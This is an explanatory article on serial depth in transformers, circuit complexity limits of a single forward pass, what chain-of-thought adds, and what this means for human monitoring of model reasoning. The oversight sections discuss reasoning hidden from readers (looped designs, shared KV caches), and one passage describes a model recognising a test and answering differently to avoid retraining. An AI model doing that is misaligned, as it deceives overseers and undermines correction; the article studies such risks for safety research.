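# Serial depth, inference-time computation and human oversight of fast-reasoning AI

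## What is serial reasoning, and how does a language model do it?

Serial reasoning is reasoning in which each step needs the result of the step before it. Long division and following a line of chess moves in one's head both work this way. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, does a limited amount of serial reasoning each time it produces a word or part of a word. To carry out a longer chain of reasoning, it writes intermediate steps as text and then uses that text as input.

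The written steps matter for safety because people can read them too. Developers use them to check what a model is doing and catch plans it should not carry out. How well this works depends on how many dependent steps the model can take without writing anything, and on how fast it takes the written ones.

### Total work and depth

Computer scientists distinguish between a task's work and its depth. Work is the total number of operations. Depth, or serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each one needs the result of the one before. Extra processors can share the work, but they cannot start an operation until its input exists.

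Counting votes takes a lot of work but very little serial depth, because many clerks can each count a pile and then add their totals in pairs. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the general result that n numbers can be summed in a tree of additions about log₂ n levels deep. With enough clerks, a million ballots can be counted in about twenty rounds of addition, although this still takes nearly a million additions.

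Now take a ball under one of three cups, with a performer swapping two cups at a time. Someone who wants to know where the ball is after the fiftieth swap has to know where it was after the forty-ninth. A second spectator does not make this any quicker. (The example has a limit. If a team has the complete list of swaps on paper, one member can work out what the first twenty-five do to every cup while another does the same for the rest, and then they join the two results. Swaps combine in a tree much as sums do. The cups show what it is like to follow a chain, but a cleverer method shortens this particular one.)

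For other tasks, nobody knows how to do the steps in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, which the paper calls "wide", the solver can fill many blanks independently. In a hard puzzle, which it calls "deep", each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but adding processors speeds up only the stack. Liu and colleagues complain that machine-learning research usually reports computation as a single number, which doesn't distinguish the two.

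In a web companion to the paper, Liu and colleagues add an example from physics. A formula directly gives the position of one ball bouncing in a box after ten seconds. With five balls, each collision depends on the results of earlier ones, and the only known way to find the final positions is to compute every collision in order. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a widely held conjecture that no shortcut exists for problems like this. The conjecture concerns the general case. Liu and colleagues concede that many instances that come up in practice may have a parallel solution, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. For example, the temperature of a room can be known without tracing the path of every molecule.

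### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models use a network design called the transformer. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, one layer at a time.

Each layer first uses attention to bring in information from earlier positions in the text. It computes three vectors at every position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then averages the values at those positions, weighted by how well their keys match the query. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and the result is the input to the next layer.

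After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. This run from the input to the next token is called a forward pass. The software then adds the chosen token to the text and starts another forward pass.

Earlier positions never draw on later ones, so their keys and values do not change when the text grows. The software can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them each time. This cache gets large. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 15.75 gigabytes for a single user with about 64,000 tokens of text, on Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters.

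Designers fix a model's number of layers when they build it, and the typical number has hardly changed in years. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, estimate that today's frontier models have about 100 layers, roughly as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, measured depth more carefully by counting elementary operations, and found the same slow growth in models with published weights. Developers have instead added serial steps by having models write more before they answer. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that leading laboratories have scaled up this kind of reasoning 10,000-fold since GPT-3.

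A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself before answering. In a small example from Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, a user asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model tries 5 and 5, writes down that the product is 25, goes back, and tries 3 and 7. The written attempt works as a scratch pad because every later forward pass takes it as input. A current model may not need a scratch pad for numbers this small, but the procedure is the same for a many-page proof.

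### Why only a written token leads back to the first layer

We can picture a language model's computation as a grid, with a column for each token, from left to right, and a row for each layer, from bottom to top. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trace the paths that information can take through this grid. Within a column, information moves up from one layer to the next. Attention moves it right, from earlier tokens to later ones. In a standard transformer, no path inside the network leads down.

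The KV cache does not change this. It holds many numbers that no person can read, and every later token draws on them, but a result from layer 60 at one token can enter the computation at a later token only from layer 61 on. In a model with 100 layers, a path can cross thousands of tokens but pass through at most 100 layers by the time it reaches the top, so a longer prompt makes the grid wider but not taller.

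A written token comes out at the top of one column and goes in at the bottom of the next, where all 100 layers are available again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, concludes that the chain of thought is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones, and describes it as a form of working memory. A chain of 1,000 tokens gives the 100-layer model up to 100,000 layer steps in sequence, against 100 for a single pass. A model may fall far short of this maximum, because each token carries only one choice from the vocabulary back to the bottom, and many tokens do little except keep the text grammatical.

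All of this holds for standard transformers, but a looped transformer sends vectors through the same layers several times before it emits a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, describes how the output of a block of layers goes straight back into that block, without the model writing any tokens in between. The small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which Raschka describes in detail, runs its 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of a 44-layer network.

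Running two passes instead of one makes the grid taller by a fixed amount, and information can still come down only as text. But MBaert (2026) points out in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* that in looped designs whose loops share one cache, an early loop at a new token can read what a late loop produced at the previous token. Information can then come down without being written as text. As a result, the number of unwritten steps in a row, which researchers call opaque serial depth, can grow with the length of the output even when each token gets only a few loops.

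### Latency and throughput

The model must generate each token before the next forward pass can start, so a chain of thought takes roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. The time per token is a measure of latency, the delay one user experiences. Throughput is the number of tokens a system produces per second for all its users together. Running more computations in parallel can raise throughput without reducing latency, just as it can add work without adding depth.

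*Human-Less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases of running a model. In the prefill phase, the hardware processes the whole prompt at once, fills the KV cache and produces the first token. In the decode phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, fetching all the model's weights from memory for each one, which takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes in a common number format, and Nvidia's A100 chip reads about 2,039 gigabytes per second, so each of these tokens takes at least about 7 milliseconds. One conversation on one such chip is therefore limited to about 145 tokens per second, and most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle during decoding.

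Operators use that idle capacity by batching, which means running many requests together so that each read from memory serves all of them and each gets one new token. Throughput is then the batch size divided by the time per token, as *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) explains. Larger batches raise throughput but lengthen each step. *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports a test of a Llama model on a small accelerator. Going from 32 to 128 requests at a time raised output from 184 to 558 tokens per second, but the time until a request finished rose from 10 to 22 seconds.

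Davies and colleagues calculated how much the two can differ on large systems, using the 405-billion-parameter Llama on 128 chips with about 4,000 tokens of text per user. Their performance model leaves out software overhead, so real systems will do somewhat worse.

| Use of the same 128 chips | Tokens per second for one user | Tokens per second in total | Time for a 10,000-token chain of thought |
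|---|---|---|---|
| One user alone | 776 | 776 | about 13 seconds |
| As many users as memory allows | 28 | 337,000 | about 6 minutes |

The full system produces more than 400 times as much text, and every single line of reasoning in it runs 28 times slower. (The last column is simple division and ignores the slight slowdown as the text grows.)

An operator can also have a model attempt the same question a hundred times in parallel and take the most common answer. This uses a hundred times the computation and often improves accuracy, but each chain of reasoning is no longer than it would be in a single attempt.

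More hardware can speed up a single chain, up to a point, by shortening each step, but the number of steps stays the same. Davies and colleagues calculate that a lone user of the same Llama model gets 86 tokens per second from 8 chips and 776 from 128, which is nine times the speed from sixteen times as many chips. The speedup is less than sixteenfold because the chips have to synchronise, exchanging partial results several times in every layer.

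### Two different problems for oversight

Human oversight of a model's reasoning can fail because the model never wrote the reasoning down, or because it wrote too much too quickly for anyone to read. These failures are easy to confuse because in both cases people don't know what the model did.

How much a model can reason without writing depends on its depth. The grid argument shows that a standard transformer must put something into its text when a task needs a long enough chain of steps. Korbak and colleagues caution that this guarantees little. The text may hold only the harmless part of the reasoning, while the incriminating part takes place inside the forward passes. Some dangerous actions may not need much reasoning. And a design with more layers, more loops or a path that bypasses the text increases how much a model can work out without writing. Running such a model more slowly does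 not help, because extra time does not let a reader see reasoning that was never written down. It might help to limit the depth between written tokens, to test what a model can do when it writes nothing, or to develop tools that interpret the internal vectors directly.

Low latency can make a model's reasoning too fast to read, even when the model writes every step in plain English. According to Lian and colleagues, chat services aim for 10 to 20 tokens per second to keep pace with a human reader. A growing share of use now comes from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task, and nobody watches their output as it appears. At 776 tokens per second, a model would write at about 40 to 80 times that reading pace. Hiring more readers works for thousands of slow chains, since each chain can have its own reader. It helps much less with a single fast chain, because a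 reader who starts in the middle has to know what came before, and the model may have acted on its conclusion before anyone reads it.

This problem calls for pauses before consequential actions, automated monitors that read at machine speed, or ways to check a result without retracing every step that led to it. Restricting the architecture does not address the problem and can make it worse, because a developer who keeps unwritten depth small pushes more of the reasoning into text that somebody has to read.

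## What can a transformer not work out in one pass?

A transformer with 100 layers takes the same 100 layer steps to produce a token whether its input is ten tokens long or a million. Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as they get longer, so a single forward pass should fail on them once they are long enough. Complexity theorists studied the same limit in shallow circuits decades ago, and their results carry over to transformers. The main result is that a single pass can do no more than a class of circuits called TC0, even in a wider model, unless the width grows impractically fast with input length. Which problems this excludes depends on unproven conjectures. The result also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it limits real models less than it may seem to.

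### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, connected without loops, that computes with bits. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its only input. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures the circuit's serial depth.

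Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length. To study a problem across all input lengths, theorists use a family of circuits, one for each length n, all built by a single simple rule, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They treat polynomial size, such as n² or n³ gates, as feasible and exponential size, such as 2ⁿ gates, as infeasible. The circuits in the table all have polynomial size.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
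|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant depth, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Does a list contain the same item twice? |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Did more than half of the voters say yes? |
| NC1 | Depth proportional to log n, with at most two inputs per gate | Is a logical formula such as (a AND b) OR (NOT c) true for given values? |
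| L | A step-by-step program with only about log n bits of working memory, enough for a few pointers into the input | Are two points in a maze connected? |
| NL | The same program, but allowed to guess, with the answer "yes" if some series of guesses succeeds | Is there a route from A to B through one-way streets? |
| P | Any program whose running time is polynomial in n | What does a given circuit output for a given input? |

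Each class contains all the ones above it. The AC0 example shows how much constant depth can achieve with enough gates. A circuit can compare all pairs of items in a list at once, about 500,000 pairs for a list of 1,000, then use a single OR gate to check whether any pair matched. Theorists proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot compute a majority, so AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0. Nobody knows which of the classes from TC0 onward actually differ from each other. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that TC0 might still equal P.

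Few people expect that, but TC0 is not a weak class. Its circuits can multiply and divide long numbers and sort long lists.

### Why one pass stays inside TC0

Several groups have proved versions of the same theorem, which Kolaitis and Sengupta survey. In one pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and internal numbers with on the order of log n bits can answer only yes-or-no questions that TC0 circuits can answer.

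The assumption about precision is reasonable. A position in a text of n tokens takes about log₂ n bits to write down, or 20 bits for a million tokens, and real hardware uses number formats of roughly that size. With a constant number of bits, a token could not spread its attention evenly over a long text, and the model would be limited to the weaker class AC0. Unlimited precision, which no computer offers, could make a transformer much more powerful.

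The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. Many parts compute a function of one or two numbers, such as a product or an exponential. Two numbers with log₂ n bits each have only n² combinations, so a circuit can hold the whole table of answers. For each row, an AND gate checks whether the input matches, and an OR gate combines the results for the rows whose answer is 1. The circuit has a few levels of gates and polynomial size.

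Attention also has to add up n terms, one for each position, and a table over n numbers would be exponentially large. Majority gates get around this. A number with about log n bits is at most polynomially large, so a table can rewrite it as tally marks: 5 becomes five ones followed by zeros. Adding n numbers then means counting the ones in a long strip of bits. A majority gate with some fixed ones or zeros among its inputs can test whether the strip holds at least k ones, and a polynomial number of these gates can test every k at the same time. One more table turns the count back into an ordinary number. (Rounding and floating-point formats take more care, but the outcome is the same.)

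A layer consists of products, exponentials, sums, a division and a small network at each position. The layer's circuit processes all positions in parallel, so its depth does not depend on the input length n. If each layer takes 30 levels, a 100-layer model becomes a circuit 3,000 levels deep, whether the input has ten tokens or a million. Because this depth is constant, the model is in TC0.

The TC0 bound is close to exact. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2024 result that transformers with log-precision numbers can compute everything in TC0 if the size of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input. The limit applies to a single pass, and a model that writes intermediate steps gets a new pass with each token.

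### Tracking five objects

The standard example of a problem thought to be beyond TC0 is a bigger version of the cup game. Five different objects sit in a row, and the task is to work out where each one ends up after a list of n rearrangements, or permutations, carried out one after the other. As with the cups, a team with the full list can merge neighbouring permutations in pairs, which takes log₂ n rounds and puts the problem in NC1. Nobody knows how to solve it in a constant number of rounds.

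There is good reason to think that nobody can. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem is NC1-complete, meaning that every problem in NC1 can be translated into it. His proof represents a logical formula as a list of permutations. If the formula is false, the list leaves all the objects where they were, and if it is true, the list moves them round in a cycle. To compute the AND of two formulas with lists A and B, the proof combines the lists into a longer one that carries out A, then B, then A in reverse, then B in reverse. If either formula is false, its list does nothing and the other list cancels against its own reverse. A rearrangement remains only if both formulas are true, because A followed by B then differs from B followed by A.

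With five objects, one can choose the cycles so that what remains is again a cycle through all five, so the trick can be repeated at every level of the formula. Each level makes the list four times as long, so a formula log₂ n levels deep needs a list of about n² permutations, which is still polynomial. With three or four objects, what remains shrinks at every level until nothing is left. Following three cups can be done by a kind of counting that majority gates can perform, so in principle a single pass can follow three cups through a list of any length.

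If a fixed-depth transformer could track five objects through any number of rearrangements in one pass, it could solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1.

The hardest problems in P are called P-complete, and every problem in P can be translated into any one of them. Liu and colleagues use the circuit value problem, the last example in the table, as their model case. Each gate is trivial to evaluate once its inputs are known, but skipping ahead seems impossible. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) mention another P-complete problem in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, which is to decide whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent. If a transformer could solve either problem in one pass at every input length, TC0 would equal P.

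### What remains unproved

Tracking five objects is impossible for a transformer in a single pass only if TC0 is smaller than NC1, and solving the circuit value problem is impossible only if TC0 is smaller than P. The second assumption is safer because it follows from the first and could be true even if the first is false.

*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems, lists TC0 ≠ NC1 as open as of 10 August 2026. Results on shallower circuits suggest how hard it is to prove. Chen, Tal and Wang showed in March 2026, in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, that some problem needs more than n² gates at depth two. The best bounds had stayed below n² for the previous decade. A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 has to rule out circuits of every polynomial size at every constant depth.

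Researchers cannot avoid the conjecture by studying neural networks directly. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) explains that a few units in an ordinary neural network can imitate a threshold gate, the more general form of a majority gate. Networks of constant depth are therefore at least as powerful as TC0 circuits, so proving without assumptions that they cannot track five objects would also show that TC0 and NC1 differ.

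By a 1997 theorem, a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires to tell whether the number of ones in its input is odd. At depth ten this is about n^1.00015, barely more than one wire per input bit. According to *TC0 wires*, a seemingly small step beyond this would prove TC0 ≠ NC1. It would take a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem that holds with every number above 1 in place of 2.41. But TC0 circuits can probably compute pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Many of the known methods for proving such bounds would provide such a test, so they should not work here.

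In *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (November 2026), Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues proved, without unproven assumptions, that at least one of two long-standing conjectures is true. The first is that some problem in NE, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, needs Boolean circuits with at least 2ⁿ/(2n) gates, which is close to the most that any problem needs. The second is a version of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers. The proof does not show which conjecture is true, and neither is about TC0 or NC1.

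On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026) compares in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both proofs show that the permanent, a certain sum over the entries of an n × n matrix, needs arithmetic circuits of more than polynomial size. VP ≠ VNP implies the version in Chukhin and colleagues' theorem, so the theorem now gives no information about Boolean circuits. VP ≠ VNP itself gives none either. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), arithmetic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones, so a problem could be hard for them but easy with AND, OR and NOT gates.

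A paper that OpenAI posted the next day contains a lower bound for checking whether a list has a repeated item. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that the bound carries over to ordinary Boolean circuits, which means that circuits solving this problem must grow faster than the list. But AC0 circuits can solve it, so the problem cannot separate TC0 from any larger class.

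Experts disagree about how long the major questions in complexity theory will stay open. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP felt close for the first time. On 3 December, Fortnow wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he expects no such proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. A proof of P ≠ NP would not settle whether TC0 equals NC1, because both classes lie inside P. But new lower bounds are being proved fast enough that the status of TC0 ≠ NC1 could change within months.

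The lack of a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ probably matters less for language models than for mathematics. If the two were equal, shallow circuits for tracking five objects would exist, but a model would still have to learn them in training.

### Width is a poor substitute for depth

Widening a transformer lets it do more at each step without giving it more steps. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth remains in TC0 even if its width grows as a polynomial in the input length n. This holds whether the extra room comes from longer vectors or from padding the input with meaningless tokens.

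With enough width, a shallow network can do a deep one's work, but the price is extreme. Take a list of 1,000 permutations of five objects, each of them one of the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. A network that merges them in pairs needs ten rounds, and for each merge it can use a table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries. To finish in three rounds it has to merge ten at a time, and that table has 60¹⁰ entries, or about 6 × 10¹⁷. (This is only the obvious method. Whether a cheap shallow one exists is the question of TC0 and NC1 again.)

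Liu and colleagues cite a test with a simulated humanoid robot in which a control network with 8 layers and a width of 256 did better than one with 4 layers and a width of 4,096.

### What a little more depth buys

Merrill and Sabharwal studied what a transformer can compute if its depth grows only logarithmically with the input length n. Their looped transformers repeat a block of middle layers about log₂ n times, so doubling the input length adds just one repetition.

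A transformer can recognise every regular language if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, n. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading each string once from left to right, such as the set of strings with an even number of commas. Tracking five objects is a task of the same kind, with their current arrangement as the machine's state. A looped transformer, which reuses layers, can recognise any regular language with 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9 layers in total, where the brackets mean rounding up. If the layers may differ, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 are enough.

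The construction merges neighbours in pairs. Each symbol acts as a rule that sends every state to a next state, and two consecutive rules combine into one rule of the same kind. Much of the proof deals with scheduling the merges and clearing old results. The transformer has to compute when each position should merge and with what, which takes a seven-layer routine for dividing small whole numbers. It also has to erase old results from the vectors, because the same block of layers will run again and leftover values would interfere with the next round.

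Log depth is also enough for graph connectivity, the question of whether a path leads from one point of a graph to another. With one-way links this problem is NL-complete, so it probably lies outside TC0 too. The transformer first marks which pairs of points have a direct link, then doubles the path length it can check in each round. For example, there is a path of at most eight steps from i to j if some point k lies at most four steps from i and j lies at most four steps from k. This takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers for a graph with n points.

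We can also use these formulas to find how long an input a model of a given depth can handle. For regular languages, a model with 32 layers can handle strings of 64 symbols, one with 80 layers about 262,000, and one with 100 layers more than eight million. Merrill and Sabharwal's own figures for 32 and 80 layers are 107 and 440,000, because they leave out the rounding. For connectivity, they calculate 128 points at 32 layers and 2.1 billion at 80, and they call the limits at 80 layers "practically unbounded". But this overlooks the width, because their construction for connectivity on n points needs n³ padding tokens, one for every choice of i, k and j. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points.

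Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers without loops on 100 million sequences of the 60 even permutations, up to 1,024 permutations long, and had the models give the running result after each one. They defined a model's reach as the last position at which it was right at least 95% of the time, and took the best of several training runs for each size. In one series of models they varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, and in another they varied the width from 128 to 1,024 at a depth of 6.

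Reach n and depth d followed the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so doubling the reach took about five more layers. For width w the line was n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7, so doubling the width added only about seven permutations to the reach. On these lines, quadrupling the depth from 6 layers to 24 raises the reach from about 23 permutations to about 310, while increasing the width eightfold, from 128 to 1,024, raises it from about 9 to about 30. A six-layer model would need vectors with hundreds of trillions of entries to reach 310 permutations.

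That last number is a highly uncertain extrapolation from four widths, and the models were small and trained only on this task. But the lines fit the data closely (r² is 0.93 for depth and 0.98 for width), and 4.8 layers per doubling is not far from the 4 in the theory. The formula guarantees only 16 permutations at 24 layers, and the trained models did much better than that.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

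Merging in pairs works because two permutations in a row make a single permutation that is no more complicated than either. Many processes lack this property. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth (depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log n) can solve it, and inherently serial otherwise. By this definition five-object tracking is parallel, although a single pass probably cannot do it for long lists. Inherently serial problems are harder, because even a looped transformer whose depth grows with log n cannot solve them in general. Researchers widely believe that P contains such problems, but this too is unproved.

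Liu and colleagues' Serial Scaling Hypothesis is that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more serial computation, not just more parallel computation. They propose four kinds of problem as inherently serial.

Cellular automata are the clearest case. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update together by a fixed rule. In Rule 110, a cell's next value depends on its current value and its two neighbours' values, which makes eight cases. The task is to predict one cell after N updates. Merging steps does not help, because two updates together depend on five cells and have 32 cases, and ten depend on 21 cells and have about two million. Mathematicians have shown that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and that prediction is P-complete for many automata.

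Liu and colleagues use a similar argument for many-body mechanics. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off walls and each other can work as a computer, so a method that predicts every such system exactly can also run every program. But the balls have to start in a carefully chosen arrangement, and the argument does not show that a typical box of balls is this hard to predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may help explain why AI-generated video often breaks the laws of physics. A model that records every object's position and motion can easily compute the next frame, but if the record omits a ball that has rolled behind a wall, the model has to reconstruct every collision since the ball was last in view.

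In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts repeatedly to collect as much reward as it can. Liu and colleagues prove that in some environments, choosing even a nearly optimal action is inherently serial. They built these environments for the proof, so it doesn't establish how common such cases are. For a more natural case, they cite data on the board game Hex. The programs in that data played perfectly only if they searched ahead during the game.

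Their last candidate is mathematical question answering. One can write a school word problem as a graph of quantities, each of which follows from earlier ones. Solving such graphs at any size is a P-complete version of the circuit value problem. This is weak support for the general claim, because the theorem is about graphs that grow without limit and a school problem has only a few steps. In harder mathematics, much of the work is finding an approach, and making several attempts in parallel can help.

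Liu and colleagues write that transformers and similar models are "provably incapable" of solving these four kinds of problem in general. This claim is too strong, because the proof depends on both the unproved separation and the hypothesis itself. The proof also covers only a single pass, as they say elsewhere in the paper.

### How much this limits a real model

For inputs up to any fixed length, a constant-depth circuit can solve the task, even if the circuit is only a gigantic lookup table. Every production model has a maximum input length, so membership in TC0 cannot show that a particular model will fail at a particular task. Predicting failure requires looking at the number of layers and the number of steps.

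In theory, 100 layers can handle very long inputs when a task allows merging in pairs. For tasks like the circuit value problem, a model may need one or more layers for each step in the chain, which would limit a 100-layer model to tens of steps. That is still plenty for a school word problem or a short plan. Experiments are needed to find out how many steps today's models actually manage, because a network that could represent a solution may never learn it.

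The proofs also concern the worst case, and the worst cases here are odd objects, such as lists of permutations that encode a formula or billiard balls that act as logic gates. Sometimes an easier problem can replace a serial one and serve the same purpose. Liu and colleagues mention game-playing and robotics systems that look only a limited number of moves ahead, and they note that a computer can quickly establish that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Some problems are too hard for the hypothesis to be of much use. If a puzzle takes exponential search, the total work is a bigger obstacle than the need to do the steps in order.

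A model that lacks the depth for a task usually still gives an answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models learn both quick rules of thumb and slower, more general procedures, and fall back on the rules of thumb when they have too few serial steps. The answers may be right on familiar cases and wrong on unusual ones, so a test of only familiar cases would not reveal the missing depth.

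Korbak and colleagues caution that some dangerous actions may need too little reasoning for these limits to matter. A model might recognise that it is being tested, recall that a certain answer would lead its developers to retrain it, and give a different one. That takes perhaps three or four dependent steps, and these theorems do not rule out a 100-layer model completing them in a single pass.

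## How much does each written step of reasoning add?

What a transformer can solve with a chain of thought depends on how the number of tokens in the chain grows with the input length n. In theory, about log n tokens add almost nothing. About n tokens are enough to track five objects through any list of rearrangements, and polynomially many are enough to solve every problem in P.

### From log n tokens to polynomially many

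*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that writes only about log n tokens can still solve only problems in TC0, like one that writes nothing. There are so few possible chains of this length that a circuit can try them all. If every token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form only 1,024 chains. The circuit contains a copy of the model for each chain, and each copy checks whether the model would have written that chain. Exactly one copy passes, and its answer is the model's answer. All the copies work at the same time, so the depth stays constant.

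The theorem does not rule out that ten written tokens help a real model a good deal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten tokens can form about 10⁵⁰ chains. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, that is roughly n^16.6, which counts as polynomial, but nobody could build a circuit of that size. The theorem does fit what theorists have found so far, since Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, know of no concrete reasoning problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help.

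A transformer that writes about n tokens for an input of length n can recognise every regular language. Merrill and Sabharwal get this from a more general result, that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each step of the machine. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that moves a head along a tape, reading and overwriting one symbol at a time.

A chain of thought cannot overwrite earlier tokens, so the transformer keeps a log. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise how the transformer finds the symbol under the head. It adds up the past moves to get the head's current position, looks for the most recent earlier step when the head was there, and reads off the symbol written at that step.

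Adding is difficult because attention computes averages, not sums. The network represents a tape head at position x as x/i after i steps, but as x/j at an earlier step j. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with what they call the layer-norm hash. The transformer forms the vector (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and scales it to length 1, which cancels the i. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 exactly when they represent the same position, so an attention head can find an earlier step at that position.

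They also prove that a Turing machine can reproduce in about t² + n² steps whatever a transformer can do with t written tokens. A model that writes n tokens can therefore solve only problems solvable in about n² time, and one that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve only problems in P. Together with the imitation result, this means that transformers with polynomially long chains solve exactly the problems in P. Such chains can be long, though. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one-way links connect two points takes on the order of n² tokens, or about a million for an input of 1,000, and they expect chains of polynomial length to be impractical for a large model.

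| Written tokens | What the transformer can solve | Precision | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in AC0 | Constant number of bits | Ordinary (softmax) attention |
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | About log n bits, fixed-point | Ordinary attention |
| About n | All regular languages, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | About log n bits | Idealised attention and normalisation for the positive half |
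| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | About log n bits | The same |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can | About log n bits | Ordinary attention |

The results in the third and fourth rows assume that a head divides its attention equally among the positions with the highest score, that a position sees only earlier positions and not itself, and that a layer can normalise a selected part of its input. Production models don't match any of these assumptions exactly, but the limits on what chains can do hold without them.

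For long inputs, a constant number of bits of precision may describe models such as Meta's Llama 2 better than log n bits. Li and colleagues point out that Llama 2 uses a 16-bit number format that cannot represent any number between 256 and 258. The model therefore cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens, although it accepts inputs of 4,096.

### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues' main theorem is that a constant-depth transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, where T is polynomial in n. The simulation needs only a constant number of bits of precision.

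The construction numbers the inputs and gates so that every gate comes after the ones it depends on. The positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position in the text, describe the circuit. Each encoding holds the number of the current gate, the type of the next gate, and the numbers of the next gate's two inputs. In each forward pass, attention fetches the values of those two inputs, a small network applies the gate to them, and the model writes the result as its next token.

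Take a circuit with two inputs, numbered 1 and 2. Gate 3 is the NOT of input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. Suppose the prompt is "0 1".

1. At position 2, the encoding holds "NOT, input 1". The model fetches 0 and writes 1.
2. At position 3, the encoding holds "AND, inputs 2 and 3". The model fetches 1 and 1 and writes 1, which is the answer.

A circuit a million gates deep takes a million tokens, but no single pass is any harder than these two.

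The vectors must be long enough to hold the number of a gate, which takes 20 bits for a million gates, so their length grows with log n. Because the positional encodings contain the circuit, each circuit and each input length needs its own model, which is not how any trained model works. The simulation of a Turing machine avoids this problem because a single transformer handles inputs of every length.

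The gate-by-gate method uses only a small part of what a forward pass can do. If the vectors can grow polynomially with n and numbers have about log n bits, T written tokens are exactly as powerful as a circuit of T + 1 gates in which each gate can solve a TC0 problem. Each written token therefore adds one round of TC0 computation, and the result of each round has to fit into one token.

For five objects, the chain of thought can simply be the current arrangement after each item on the list.

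| Next item on the list | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last object to the front | E B A C D |
| Reverse the row | D C A B E |
| Swap the second and the fifth | D E A B C |

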